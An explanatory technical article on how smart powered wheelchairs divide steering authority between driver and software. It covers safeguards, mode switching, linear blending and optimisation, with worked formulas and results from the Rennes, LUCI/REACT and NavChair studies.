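# Shared control in smart wheelchairs: how authority is divided between driver and software

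## What a shared-control wheelchair is and how authority can be divided

A powered wheelchair is a motorised chair that its occupant steers, usually with a joystick. A smart wheelchair also has sensors and a computer that can help with driving. Simpson (2005), in *Smart wheelchairs*, dates the research to the early 1980s and describes building these chairs either by adding a computer and sensors to a standard powered chair or by putting a seat on a mobile robot.

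In a shared-control wheelchair, the driver and the software both influence the chair's motion during the same trip, whereas some other smart wheelchairs drive themselves to a destination while the occupant supervises. Suppose a driver pushes the joystick straight ahead towards a doorway, but the chair is ten centimetres off centre. The sensors detect the door frame, and the software computes a slight turn to the left. The motors now have two different commands, so the chair's designers need a rule for how much each command counts at each moment. This rule is called arbitration, and it can differ greatly between chairs with similar hardware.

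A few such systems are on sale. Loke, Goh and colleagues, in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, count two systems for powered wheelchairs that work without changes to the building, the Smile Smart System and LUCI. The Strutt ev1c, part wheelchair and part mobility scooter, can drive itself from room to room in a mapped home and has automatic safety measures for when the driver steers, according to TechRadar's *I rode in a self-driving powered wheelchair that avoids obstacles and people*, published in September 2026.

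### From joystick to motors

A joystick reports how far the driver has pushed it and in which direction. The wheelchair's electronics turn that into a command (v, ω): a forward speed v, in metres per second, and a turning rate ω, in radians per second. Loke and colleagues picture the joystick's range as a circle around its rest position. The direction of a push sets the turning part of the command, and the size of the push sets the speed part. In a chair with one motor on each side, the command then fixes the speeds of two drive wheels a distance b apart:

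v_left = v − ωb/2 and v_right = v + ωb/2

With the wheels 0.6 m apart, the command (0.5, 0.5) runs the left wheel at 0.35 m/s and the right wheel at 0.65 m/s, so the chair curves to the left.

The computer usually goes between the joystick and the motor controller. This was easy in early add-on systems because the joystick produced a continuous stream of voltages, which the add-on intercepted, altered and passed on. Manufacturers later moved to proprietary digital connections, and Simpson describes one add-on that then needed a different interface for each brand. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoNav Chair*, avoided the problem by using the port that the manufacturer provides for alternative controls. A laptop computes the speeds, and a custom circuit board turns them into two voltages between 4.8 and 7.2 V, one for forward speed and one for turning. The port's own electronics convert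 those voltages into digital messages for the wheelchair base. Argall, in *Modular and Adaptive Wheelchair Automation*, proposed putting the computer in the same position, partly because this should leave the chair's warranty intact, and priced the add-on parts at $670 to $1,140.

A computer between the joystick and the motors can pass the driver's command on unchanged, reduce it, change its direction or replace it. Because nothing mechanical connects the joystick to the wheels, the driver can't feel through the joystick which of these has happened unless the designers add feedback.

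### Who the drivers are, and why many do not want full autonomy

Researchers build these chairs for people who have trouble using ordinary powered wheelchairs. Simpson lists low vision, loss of part of the visual field, spasticity, tremor and cognitive deficits as causes. In a survey of clinicians that he cites, 9 to 10 percent of patients who had received powered-wheelchair training found the chair extremely difficult or impossible to use in daily life, and 40 percent had the same difficulty with steering and manoeuvring.

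The interface is often part of the difficulty. People who cannot work a joystick may use a sip-and-puff switch, which they operate by blowing or sucking on a straw, or a head array, a set of sensors in the headrest. The sip-and-puff switch that Loke and colleagues used offers four commands, each of fixed strength. A driver can switch on continuous forward motion and then steer, but cannot make a turn slightly gentler. In *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots*, Argall calls it a paradox that people with more severe motor impairments often find it harder to operate the machines that would help them.

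Drivers can also have several impairments at once, and someone who needs no help in the morning may need a good deal by evening. One of the four drivers in the study by Loke and colleagues has cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing. He steers with his left hand, holds a sight cane in his right, and veers off course when he tries to go straight. Another uses a head array after a spinal cord injury and says that driving safely among people and objects is mentally tiring. In *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives* (Kairy, Rushton and colleagues, 2014), a caregiver says he takes over the joystick when the driver tires.

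Many users object to letting the chair do all the driving. Kairy and colleagues showed a video of a prototype to 12 powered-wheelchair users and 4 caregivers in Montreal. The viewers liked the obstacle avoidance, especially for doorways, lifts and crowds, but users wanted to keep doing whatever they still could. A 22-year-old man with muscular dystrophy feared that a chair that drove itself would make him lazy. A 25-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis trusted her own control more than a machine's reactions, while others expected the chair to react faster than they could. Half saw a use for automatic path following, and the rest preferred to find their own way through a shopping centre.

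People show the same preference with other assistive machines. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) asked people with limited upper-limb mobility how much automation they wanted from an assistive robot, on a scale from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation* warns, on medical grounds, that relying heavily on automatic driving does nothing to maintain the physical abilities a person still has.

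These findings come mostly from people who can already drive. The Montreal group had used powered chairs for at least three years, and the researchers excluded people whose cognitive disabilities might limit their participation in an interview. Simpson considers an autonomous chair most suitable for someone who cannot plan a route and spends most of the day in one building.

### The families of arbitration

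*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a study of a robot arm, sorts the rules for sharing control by their mathematics. Control can switch entirely between human and machine, an explicit function can mix their commands, or an optimisation can produce the final command. Wheelchair research needs a slightly finer division.

| Family | What the software does with the driver's command | What the software must know | Who has the last word |
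|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Passes it on until an obstacle is near, then stops, slows or deflects the chair | Nearby obstacles and drop-offs; no goal | Driver in open space, software near obstacles |
| Switching between modes | Treats it differently in each mode, such as door passage or wall following | Obstacles and, if it picks the mode itself, the kind of situation | Whoever selects the mode |
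| Linear blending | Averages it with a command of its own | Obstacles, usually a goal, and a weight | Neither, unless the weight is 0 or 1 |
| Optimisation or probabilistic inference | Uses it as evidence of the goal or as one term in a cost, then searches for the best command | Obstacles, a model of the chair's motion, and possible goals or a model of how the driver steers | Software, in a choice that the driver's input shapes |
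| Adaptive levels | Gives it more or less weight as the driver's performance changes | A running measure of skill, fatigue or success | Whoever the current level favours |
| Learned rules | Applies a rule fitted to recorded driving | Examples that resemble the present situation | Depends on the fitted rule |

The last two families describe how a rule gets its settings, so either can be combined with any of the other four. Argall gives an example of each. In one project, the software computes a measure of trust in the driver and shifts control accordingly. The measure is based on past performance and how well the driver's commands agree with an automatic controller's. In another, the software measures how much a set of demonstrated drives varies at each point. Where the drives differ widely, the task evidently tolerates deviation, so the driver keeps more control.

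Either the driver or the software can switch between modes. On the TinMan chair, the driver turned a dial to set the amount of obstacle avoidance, whereas NavChair, an experimental chair from the University of Michigan, chose its mode automatically. Cowan, Fregly and colleagues (2012) write in *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* that switching by hand is tiring and adds mental load, and that hard-coded switching may not suit the individual driver.

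The CoNav chair, described by Xu and colleagues, divides authority through optimisation. It predicts where the driver's joystick input and its own route plan would each take it, and averages the two paths. It then searches for the sequence of commands that follows the average path most closely while staying in free space, so it can depart from that path to avoid an obstacle. A thesis on *shared control for wheelchair interfaces* uses a probabilistic version for users of head arrays and sip-and-puff switches. It models the driver's command and the planner's output as random variables and sends the motors the velocity that is most probable under both together.

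Some wheelchairs do not fit the divisions in the table. Cowan and colleagues describe one that follows routes recorded by a helper, who walks the chair along them. The driver sets the speed, starts and stops, and can move the chair off the route to get around something. The chair then behaves as if a spring tied it to the route, and it returns once the driver lets go. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "parallel" for schemes in which human and machine act at the same time on separate parts of a task, and this chair comes close to that.

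The last column of the table also leaves out the driver's ability to override the software. LUCI has a button that overrides it temporarily, and Strutt's ev¹ has a manual mode. In that sense, drivers of either have the final say, if they can reach the control and notice in time that they need it.

### Linear blending and α

Linear blending has the simplest formula, and the other rules are easiest to understand by comparison with it:

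u = (1 − α)·u_driver + α·u_software

Here u is the command sent to the motors, and α is the software's share, from 0 (driver alone) to 1 (software alone). This notation follows Farhadi and colleagues. Argall uses α for the driver's share, so the values from that work are converted here.

Take a driver who pushes straight ahead at 0.8 m/s, the command (0.8, 0), while the software computes a slower left turn, (0.4, 0.5). With α = 0.25 the chair receives

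v = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 m/s and ω = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 rad/s,

which is nearly what the driver asked for, with a slight drift to the left. With α = 0.75 it receives (0.5, 0.375), which is mostly the software's turn.

The formula doesn't specify what the chair should do when the driver releases the joystick. If the driver lets go in this example and α stays at 0.25, the chair keeps moving at 0.1 m/s because the software's command still has a quarter of the weight. Argall therefore defines two versions of the rule. In one, a zero command hands control to the software, which suits a driver who wants to rest, and in the other, it stops the chair.

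The weight can vary. Argall's system projects the blended command three seconds ahead and checks the resulting path for collisions. If it finds one, it raises α step by step until the path is clear, then gives control back when the driver turns away from the obstacle. The check matters because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe, as when the driver steers left of a post and the software steers right of it.

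### Where the software's command comes from

Most obstacle avoidance starts from a local map that moves with the chair. This map is usually an occupancy grid, which divides the nearby floor into small squares and stores an estimate of whether each one is occupied. A local planner reads the grid many times a second and computes the chair's next movement. Three kinds of local planner recur in wheelchair research.

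A potential field planner models the goal as pulling the chair and each obstacle as pushing it away, more strongly the closer it is. The chair moves in the direction of the combined force. It can stall where the forces cancel, for instance in front of a doorway when the push from the two doorposts equals the pull from the goal beyond.

The vector field histogram reduces the grid to a measure of how obstructed each direction around the chair is. Directions with few obstacles form valleys, and the planner steers into the valley closest to the desired direction among those wide enough for the chair.

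The dynamic window approach searches among commands (v, ω), each a forward speed and a turning rate. It keeps only those that the motors can reach within the next fraction of a second and that would still let the chair stop before hitting an obstacle. It then scores them on progress towards the target, clearance from obstacles and speed, and picks the best.

All three need a target, which the joystick can supply. A planner can use the direction of the driver's push as the desired direction and avoid obstacles without being given the driver's final destination.

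### Two ways to be wrong

The software can misperceive the surroundings, or it can misjudge the goal. Perception errors come from the sensors and the map. Sonar, which measures distance by echo, works well when the sound strikes a surface head on, but the echo may never return if the sound strikes at an angle, and one sensor can pick up another's echo. Infrared sensors have trouble with dark or transparent surfaces. These errors persist in newer hardware. Strutt's *Driving Smart* (2026), the maker's guide to the ev¹, warns that the chair may miss glass doors or stop for tall grass, and that it occasionally stops for obstacles that do not exist.

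The same guide describes an error of the other kind, which can happen even when the ev¹ perceives the corridor perfectly. In one assistance mode, the ev¹ steers around obstacles along the driver's direction of travel. If the driver doesn't nudge it left or right at a T-junction, it may take either branch, including the wrong one.

Argall keeps the two apart in a formula. For each door that the chair detects, the software computes a confidence c that the driver wants to go through it:

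c = p·[β·2/(1 + e^φ) + (1 − β)·2/(1 + e^d)], with β = min(1, d)

The factor p is the confidence that the door exists. The term in brackets concerns the goal, where φ is the angle between the chair's heading and the next point on the way through the door, and d is the distance to that point. More than a metre from the point, only φ matters, and closer in, d dominates. In a test run, the chair first "detected" a door that was not there and was heading towards it, but the low p kept c low. The chair then turned towards two real doors side by side, and both scored high. The software had detected these doors correctly but had not yet settled on one, because it adopts a goal only when the confidence for that goal passes a threshold and clearly exceeds the runner-up's. One door scored clearly higher only after the driver steered further.

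Better sensors would have removed the phantom door but would not have helped the software choose between the real ones. A safeguard does not estimate the driver's goal, so it cannot get the goal wrong, but it can still obstruct a driver who wants to pull up close to a desk. Rules that estimate the goal can push the chair towards the wrong place, and Oh and colleagues note that the user then "fights" the assistance and has more work to do.

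The two errors also differ in who can catch them. Drivers know their goal and can correct a wrong guess about it, if the arbitration leaves them enough authority and the interface can express the correction. Either the driver or the sensors may be better at detecting obstacles. Drivers with good sight will see a glass door that the sensors miss, while drivers with impaired vision may depend on the sensors for obstacles they cannot check themselves.

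## Safeguards that only stop, slow or deflect the driver

When the chair nears something it could hit or drive off, a safeguard can stop it (a veto), slow it as the gap shrinks (speed scaling), or turn it slightly to pass the obstacle (deflection). Guardian functions in some cars follow the same principle.

### The Rennes module

Engineers at INSA Rennes, an engineering school, and clinicians at Pôle Saint-Hélier, a rehabilitation centre in the same city, have developed a wheelchair add-on that can stop, slow or deflect the driver. Babel, Pasteau and colleagues tested an earlier version with 25 patients (*HandiViz project*, 2015). Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues then compared driving with a later version with driving the same chair unassisted (*SWADAPT1*, 2021).

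The sensors sit under the footrests, along the sides and behind the seat. The trial report calls them infrared in some places and ultrasonic in others. *Assistive Robotic Technologies for Next-Generation Smart Wheelchairs* (Morbidi, Devigne and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 48 sensors that time the return of a light pulse. Each measures distances of up to 4 m, up to 50 times a second.

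From these distances the computer calculates which combinations of forward speed (v) and turning rate (ω) are safe at that moment. On a graph of the two, every nearby obstacle cuts off a part. Morbidi and colleagues call the remaining part the allowed area and the parts cut off the forbidden area. A joystick command in the allowed area goes straight to the motors, while the module gradually corrects one in the forbidden area. The calculation needs little computing power, hence the title of the engineering paper by Devigne, Karakkat-Narayanan and colleagues (2016), *Low complex sensor-based shared control for power wheelchair navigation*.

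The chair stops about 15 cm short of an obstacle straight ahead and steers around one that it approaches at an angle. Releasing the joystick ends any assisted manoeuvre. The module keeps the safety functions of the chair's Penny & Giles control electronics, which stop the chair whenever the joystick returns to rest.

### Veto and speed scaling

Any safeguard has to act early enough for the chair to stop. If the chair travels at speed v, the system takes a time t to react and the brakes then slow the chair at a rate a, the stopping distance is

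s = v·t + v²/(2a)

If the software starts braking after 0.2 s and slows the chair at 1.5 m/s², both values chosen for illustration, a chair moving at an indoor speed of 0.6 m/s travels 0.12 m during the delay and 0.12 m while braking, so it stops in 0.24 m. If a driver takes a full second to react, the chair stops in 0.72 m. Morbidi and colleagues describe a version of the chair model used in Rennes that can reach 10 km/h, or 2.8 m/s. At that speed, the chair needs 3.1 m to stop under software control, which is most of a 4 m sensor range.

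A veto sets the chair's speed to zero when the stopping distance equals or exceeds the free distance ahead. This rule is easy to check, but the chair brakes without warning, and the driver must then find a way round unaided. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes a system that addresses the second problem by pairing its anti-collision function with audio prompts that help the driver manoeuvre around the obstacle.

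Speed scaling uses the same formula in reverse, to find the highest speed from which the chair could still stop in the space available:

v_max = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·s)

With half a metre free, the limit is 0.96 m/s, and with 5 cm free it is 0.19 m/s, so the chair slows gradually as it gets closer. LUCI, the commercial add-on, uses similar speed limits. According to Loke and colleagues, it divides the surroundings into eight zones and recalculates limits on forward speed and turning for each zone ten times a second. The driver still chooses the direction, so the software slows a chair heading for a doorpost but does not steer it away.

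### Deflection as the smallest correction

Deflection also changes the direction. A common way to do this is to search for the safe command closest to the driver's command (v_d, ω_d). In a generic version, the software minimises

(v − v_d)² + r²(ω − ω_d)²

subject to p·v + q·ω ≤ c for every nearby obstacle.

Here r is half the distance between the drive wheels, so the chosen command is the one that changes the wheel speeds least. The sum p·v + q·ω is the speed at which the nearest part of the chair approaches the obstacle. The cap c decreases as the gap narrows and reaches zero at a set margin, such as 15 cm.

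Suppose a driver pushes straight ahead at 0.6 m/s while the chair is heading towards a wall on its left at an angle of 30 degrees. The front left corner, half a metre ahead of the drive axle and 0.3 m to the left of the centre line, is 30 cm from the wall. Its closing speed is 0.5v + 0.283ω, which comes to 0.3 m/s for the driver's command. Let the cap at this distance be 0.15 m/s. The three kinds of intervention then give different results:

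| Intervention | Command sent to the motors | What the chair does |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | (0, 0) | Stops |
| Speed scaling | (0.3, 0) | Continues towards the wall at half speed |
| Deflection | (0.53, −0.41) | Keeps most of its speed and turns right, away from the wall |

If the wall is straight ahead instead, both front corners matter, and their closing speeds are v − 0.3ω and v + 0.3ω. Turning in either direction makes one corner approach the wall faster, so turning doesn't help. The best available command is to drive straight ahead at the capped speed, which falls to zero at the margin. A single rule can therefore make the chair stop in front of a wall or skirt it at an angle, the two behaviours that Leblong and colleagues describe.

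The rule also lets the chair stop when the driver releases the joystick. The command (0, 0) never exceeds a cap, so the rule leaves it unchanged, whereas a linear blend with a fixed α would let the chair creep forward. Averaging can also combine two safe commands into an unsafe one. The search cannot do this if the sensors have found every obstacle, because it accepts only commands that satisfy every constraint.

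Software can also search over a short list of directions, as NavChair did with its map of nearby obstacles.

### What the Rennes trials found

Leblong and colleagues ran SWADAPT1 in June 2019 with 23 adults, including people with spinal cord injuries, multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy. None had a cognitive disorder, and all already got around mainly by powered wheelchair. The researchers excluded people with driving difficulties because they wanted drivers experienced enough to keep control if the prototype failed.

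The participants drove three circuits on three visits about a week apart. The first circuit covered basic manoeuvres such as turning and reversing, and the second added slopes and obstacles on the ground. The third included an emergency stop, pulling up to a table, reversing out of a mock lift and getting round a moving obstacle. Each person drove each circuit six times in a 62 cm wide chair, with the module switched on or off in random order. Neither the drivers nor the two occupational therapists who counted collisions knew which setting was active, although drivers could presumably guess that the module was on if the chair stopped short of a wall.

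| Circuit | Path width | Drivers who collided, without / with module | Mean collisions, without / with | Mean time in seconds, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | 7 / 6 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 85.1 / 87.0 |
| 2 | 0.9–2 m | 1 / 0 | 0.04 / 0 | 102.1 / 102.0 |
| 3 | 0.75–1.1 m | 14 / 9 | 2.0 / 0.65 | 173.5 / 178.8 |

Only the third of the three circuits showed a statistically significant drop in collisions (p = 0.028 in the results, 0.038 in the abstract). This is moderate evidence, because neither p-value meets the threshold of 0.017 that a simple correction for three tests requires. The first two circuits were too easy for these drivers to reveal much.

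Drivers also took significantly longer with the module on circuits 1 and 3, by about 2 and 5 seconds respectively, although the conclusion in the abstract is that it did not reduce speed. These delays are small given that there were two thirds fewer collisions on the hardest circuit. Ratings of mental workload and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

Individual results varied a good deal around the average. With the module, eleven drivers had fewer collisions on circuit 3, seven had the same number and five had more. Four of those five had no collisions without it. Each driver had so few collisions that this may be chance, but an unexpected correction could also disrupt a driver who was managing well.

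The follow-up trial, SWADAPT2, recruited people who had trouble driving. Morbidi and colleagues report that the module significantly reduced collisions in this trial too. Among the 18 drivers in the final results, the mean number of collisions fell from 2.16 to 0.36 on the second circuit and from 7.3 to 1.33 on the third, without a loss of speed. On the hardest circuit, the module prevented about six collisions per driver, compared with 1.35 for the experienced drivers in SWADAPT1.

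All of this took place on prepared courses. INSA Rennes' *Smart power wheelchair*, the designers' own project page, describes a less controlled test in which 20 wheelchair users drove an equipped chair around two museums. It reports that relatives who came along soon stopped worrying about accidents. It also reports that more than 300 people have tried the system and calls it "ready for technological transfer", meaning it is not yet a product.

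### Slowing compared with deflecting

The product LUCI allows a direct comparison between speed scaling and deflection. Loke and colleagues, one of whom works for LUCI's maker, added a deflection program called REACT to it and published the results in July 2026. REACT acts only when LUCI's speed limit has become severe and the driver's command exceeds it. It then scores 21 directions within a 120-degree cone around the driver's chosen direction, based on how fast the chair could safely go that way and how close the direction is to what the driver asked for. The chair takes the direction with the best score, never going faster than the driver commanded.

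Three drivers completed the sessions without help, with LUCI alone and with LUCI plus REACT. The researchers counted collisions, drop-offs and emergency stops by the experimenters as safety incidents. The man who drives with a sip-and-puff switch had 16 incidents without help, 9 with LUCI and 3 with REACT added. His switch makes fine steering corrections hard, and REACT makes them for him by deflecting the chair. The man with cerebral palsy who drives with a sight cane in one hand had 33 incidents without help, 4 with LUCI and 7 with REACT added. Slowing the chair was enough for him, as adding deflection didn't make him safer.

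He rated his own performance highest with REACT but thought himself less likely to do the same tasks with it in everyday life. Loke and colleagues suggest that the frequent changes of heading disorientated him because of his impaired vision, and he later preferred a setting with less redirection. Speed scaling keeps the chair on the path the driver chose, which is easier to follow for someone who can't see why the chair would turn. The third driver was skilled and had 3, 3 and 2 incidents, so neither kind of help had much to improve. These explanations are tentative because the study had only three participants.

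### Desks, lifts and other places the driver wants to be close to

A safeguard cannot distinguish a desk the driver wants to sit at from one the driver is about to hit, because the distances are the same in both cases. If a chair stops 15 cm short of whatever is in front of it, a driver with a short reach may be unable to press a lift button, get close enough to a bed for a transfer or put their knees under a table.

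LUCI's safety paper, printed in the trade magazine Mobility Management (2021), explains that LUCI does not limit the chair for obstacles above its power base, the low part that holds the motors. This lets the chair roll under a tabletop. A driver who wants it to stop at the same spot every time can put a box under the table. However, LUCI does not protect the driver from a tabletop that is too low for their knees. The exception also doesn't help a driver reach a lift panel on a flat wall, because the wall is an obstacle at every height.

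Designers can also make the margins adjustable. The third circuit in SWADAPT1 had 75 cm gaps for a 62 cm wide chair, which leaves 6.5 cm on each side. The Rennes module must therefore allow much smaller gaps at the sides than in front, because otherwise nobody could have finished the circuit. INSA Rennes also lets the installer tune a few settings for each user and fit sensors only where that person needs them, such as at the back for reversing out of lifts.

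Margins that are too wide can trap the chair. In a small lift, for example, it may have one wall at the margin in front and another at the margin behind. The generic rule above then requires v + 0.3|ω| ≤ 0 for the front wall and v ≥ 0.3|ω| for the back wall, and only the command (0, 0) satisfies both. The driver may have 15 cm of space at each end, enough to turn round in several small moves, but the software blocks every one of them.

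A driver blocked by a safeguard can usually override it. According to Mobility Management, LUCI's override button suspends both collision and drop-off protection for 20 seconds, so a driver who presses it to get closer to a desk near a staircase loses both. Loke and colleagues let drivers turn off REACT's deflection separately and keep LUCI's speed limits. They also let drivers operate both overrides through external switches.

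Drivers also need the override for LUCI's false alarms. According to company tests reported in Mobility Management, the rate at which an experienced driver would have to override LUCI with no valid obstacle present is about 4 percent. Some of these false alarms are deliberate, since LUCI slows or stops the chair when the sensor data are unclear. For example, it checks the ground about 2.5 m ahead and slows the chair to walking speed if it cannot make out the surface. With the braking figures used earlier, a chair at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s can stop in 0.93 m, which leaves time to react if the ground ends in a kerb.

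### Obstacles the sensors miss

Caution of this kind works only if the sensors register that something is unclear. According to Mobility Management, the company's own tests include more than 275 attempted collisions per wheelchair model. LUCI always slowed the chair for a detected stationary object and stopped it completely before contact in about 95 percent of cases. But LUCI may fail to detect cables and other small objects, and something that moves across the chair's path may appear too late. Mobility Management also warns that LUCI detects speed bumps and parking blocks less well when the seat is raised, because this lifts the front sensor.

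Drop-offs are a separate problem because sensors that detect raised obstacles miss the edge of a step. The SWADAPT1 module reacted only to raised obstacles. In *Assisting power wheelchair driving on a sidewalk*, Devigne, Pasteau and colleagues (2018) extended the Rennes approach to kerbs by treating the edge as another obstacle that limits speed. In simulations and one experiment, the chair slowed progressively as it approached the edge. Pôle Saint Hélier's registration of a third trial, *Evaluation of a Robotic Assistance Module Against Positive and Negative Obstacles*, covers a module for both kinds of obstacle and lists the trial as completed.

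A driver notices a false alarm at once, because the chair slows for no visible reason, and can press the override. If the safeguard misses an obstacle, the chair keeps moving as commanded, just as it does when the way is clear, and a driver who has come to rely on the safeguard may not be looking.

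## How NavChair chose its operating mode

A safeguard keeps the chair away from a doorpost whether the driver wants to go past the door or through it. A wide safety margin can keep the chair from entering the doorway, but a narrow one lets it pass close to everything else. The University of Michigan team that developed NavChair in the 1990s addressed this by giving the chair several operating modes, each of which divided authority differently, and software to choose between them.

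*NavChair* (Simpson, Levine and colleagues, 1998) describes a standard powered wheelchair with a 33 MHz computer and 12 sonar sensors along the front of its lap tray. Drivers who could not use a joystick could speak one of nine commands, such as "soft left" for a turn of about 10 degrees and "hard left" for about 20. Nine commands were enough because the software made the finer corrections.

### From obstacle map to direction

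The software worked out the chair's motion in four steps:

1. It entered the sonar readings in a certainty grid, an occupancy grid in which each square held a count of how often a reading had placed an object there. A real obstacle built up a high count and a stray echo did not.
2. It converted the grid into a polar histogram h(θ), the density of obstacles in each direction θ around the chair.
3. It added a parabola w(θ) with its lowest point at the joystick direction, and chose the direction in which the sum s(θ) = h(θ) + w(θ) was smallest.
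4. It set the speed according to how close obstacles were to the chair's projected path, using the chair's true rectangular outline.

The parabola decides who has more say over the direction. It can be written as w(θ) = k(θ − θ_j)², where θ_j is the joystick direction and k is the steepness. Suppose a driver points the joystick straight at an obstacle and there is more room on the left. With invented densities, and angles counted in steps of 15 degrees, the sums are:

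| Direction | Density h | Sum with k = 1 | Sum with k = 3 | Sum with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| 15° left | 6 | 7 | **9** | 11 |
| 30° left | 2 | **6** | 14 | 22 |
| 45° left | 1 | 10 | 28 | 46 |

With k = 1, the smallest sum is 6, and the chair turns 30 degrees left. With k = 3, the smallest sum is 9, and the chair turns only 15 degrees left. With k = 5, the chair goes where the joystick points. So a flat parabola works like a large α in a linear blend, and a steep one like a small α. Unlike a blend, the method picks one direction instead of averaging two. If there is room on both sides of a post, the sum can dip on each side, and the chair takes the lower dip.

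A steep parabola can leave the chair pointing at an obstacle, as the last column shows. In *NavChair*, a separate paper on the same chair, Levine, Bell and Koren accept this and rely on the fourth step to prevent a collision. They base the speed on the square root of the distance to the nearest obstacle in the chair's path, so the chair stops smoothly a set distance away.

The NavChair team started with the ordinary vector field histogram, which picks the clear direction closest to where the joystick points. This method let robots move through clutter with little loss of speed, but a person in the chair experienced sudden, unpredictable turns. Its influence on the chair's motion was also fixed, so the designers could not give the driver more control in some places than in others.

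Levine and colleagues compared the two methods in a U-shaped corridor about 30 m long and 2 m wide, with two right-angle turns and a stretch of glass wall. A blindfolded user pointed the joystick either straight ahead or at about 45 degrees to a wall, and moved it if the chair stopped. The new method was about as fast as the old one and smoother. The index of jerkiness fell from 0.95 to 0.58 with the joystick towards the wall, and from 0.68 to 0.55 with it straight ahead. The blindfolded user averaged just under 0.8 m/s without a collision, about half the 1.62 m/s of an experienced, unassisted driver who could see. The software could evidently detect obstacles on this route, but the route required very few decisions from the user.

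### Three modes and how the driver leaves them

General obstacle avoidance was the default mode and gave the software the most authority. It combined a wide parabola with the vector force field, a form of potential field that adds up the repulsion from obstacles at five points on the chair. The chair stayed in this mode until another took over, even if the driver steered in a new direction.

Door passage mode turned off the vector force field and used a narrow parabola. Obstacle density is high at the doorposts and lower between them, so when the driver pointed roughly at the opening, the chair slowed down and moved towards the middle. The narrow parabola kept the chair close to the joystick direction, so the driver could still leave by pointing away from the door. Much of the help in this mode thus came from limiting the software's ability to steer away from the doorposts.

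The method could still fail, usually when the chair approached the door at an angle. The driver then had to back up without rear sensors and try again.

In automatic wall following, NavChair used the sensors facing the wall to stay parallel to it and those at the front and on the other side to detect obstacles, slowing as one came near. It used neither of the two avoidance methods in this mode. The driver only had to point the joystick roughly along the wall. Pointing it in a sufficiently different direction ended the mode.

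None of the three modes suited a driver who wanted to pull up to a desk, which also causes trouble for safeguards. Levine and colleagues listed a "close approach" mode among the chair's modes, but in 1998 Simpson and colleagues still described it as planned.

### What the driving tests measured

Simpson and colleagues report three tests of the modes, each with one able-bodied driver. In the first, the driver steered a slalom course through a crowded room. In another, he drove down an empty hallway. He made ten runs in each condition.

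| Course and condition | Mean time (s) | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean minimum clearance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom, general avoidance | 9.35 | 0.61 | 59 |
| Slalom, no help | 7.09 | 0.76 | 53 |
| Hallway, wall following | 9.13 | 0.76 | 41 |
| Hallway, general avoidance | 11.27 | 0.63 | 56 |
| Hallway, no help | 4.6 | 1.45 | 32 |

In the hallway test, wall following was faster than general avoidance and let the chair travel closer to the wall, which suggests that a special mode is worth having. But the test conditions favoured wall following, because in the avoidance condition the driver held the joystick at 45 degrees to the wall and the software had to keep turning the chair away from where he was pointing. A driver steering straight down the middle might have lost less time.

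In the door test, the chair made ten attempts in each mode at each opening width. Door passage mode got it through much narrower gaps than general avoidance did. At 32 inches (81 cm), the minimum that a US federal board had set for wheelchair access in federal buildings, door passage mode succeeded 70 percent of the time. This is a modest result for a mode dedicated to doors, because drivers should expect to meet openings of that width. Without the software's help, the same chair could pass through an opening of 25 inches (63.5 cm), its own width.

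These tests show that the modes behave differently, but because the driver was able-bodied, they cannot show whether the modes help the people the chair was for. By 1998 the team had held only an informal session with one potential user. The team's impression was that the software's help improved the driving of people who had difficulty and hindered those who did not, mainly by slowing them down.

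### Choosing a mode from sonar and a map

Letting the driver choose among NavChair's modes requires an additional input, which some of the intended users could not operate. Software that chooses from the surroundings alone may not be able to tell where the driver wants to go. Levine and colleagues give the example of a chair approaching a doorway. The driver may want to go through the door or past it, and the sensors detect the same door in both cases.

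The selection method that Simpson and colleagues describe combined sonar readings with a topological map. The sonar provided evidence of a door in front of the chair or a wall beside it. The map represented a building as a set of places and the connections between them, without needing exact distances. By using both, the method could give less weight to a door in a corridor that people mostly drive along than to a door at the entrance to an office.

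A Bayesian network combined the two. Such a network represents how uncertain facts depend on one another, and uses Bayes' theorem to update their probabilities when evidence arrives. For the chair's present location l and each mode m, the calculation comes down to

P(m | evidence) ∝ P(m | l) · P(door readings | l, m) · P(wall readings | l, m)

The first factor is the prior, the probability that m is the right mode at this location before the sonar readings count. The other two are likelihoods, which measure how well the readings fit that mode at that location. To get the likelihood for the door readings, the software considers both possibilities:

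P(door readings | l, m) = P(readings | door) · P(door | l, m) + P(readings | no door) · P(no door | l, m)

It does the same for walls, scales the results so that they add up to 1, and selects the mode with the highest probability.

Take a place where door passage has a prior of 0.3 and general avoidance 0.7. Let the door readings have a likelihood of 0.8 under door passage and 0.2 under general avoidance, and suppose the wall readings favour neither. All these numbers are invented. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the probability of door passage is

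0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

and the chair switches to door passage mode. Where the prior for door passage is only 0.1, the same readings give 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31, and the chair stays in general avoidance.

A probability of 0.63 leaves room for doubt, and sonar readings fluctuate. If the next readings have likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability in the first example drops to 0.39 and general avoidance becomes the more probable mode again. Repeated switches would make the ride uncomfortable, so the designers limited how often the chair could change mode. This limit can also delay a change that the driver needs.

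The network estimated which mode usually suited a place and a set of sonar readings. It did not use joystick input, so the driver's intention on a particular trip had no direct effect on the choice. The driver could act on that intention only once a mode was running, by steering away from the door or the wall. Simpson and colleagues planned to add a model of the user as a further source of evidence.

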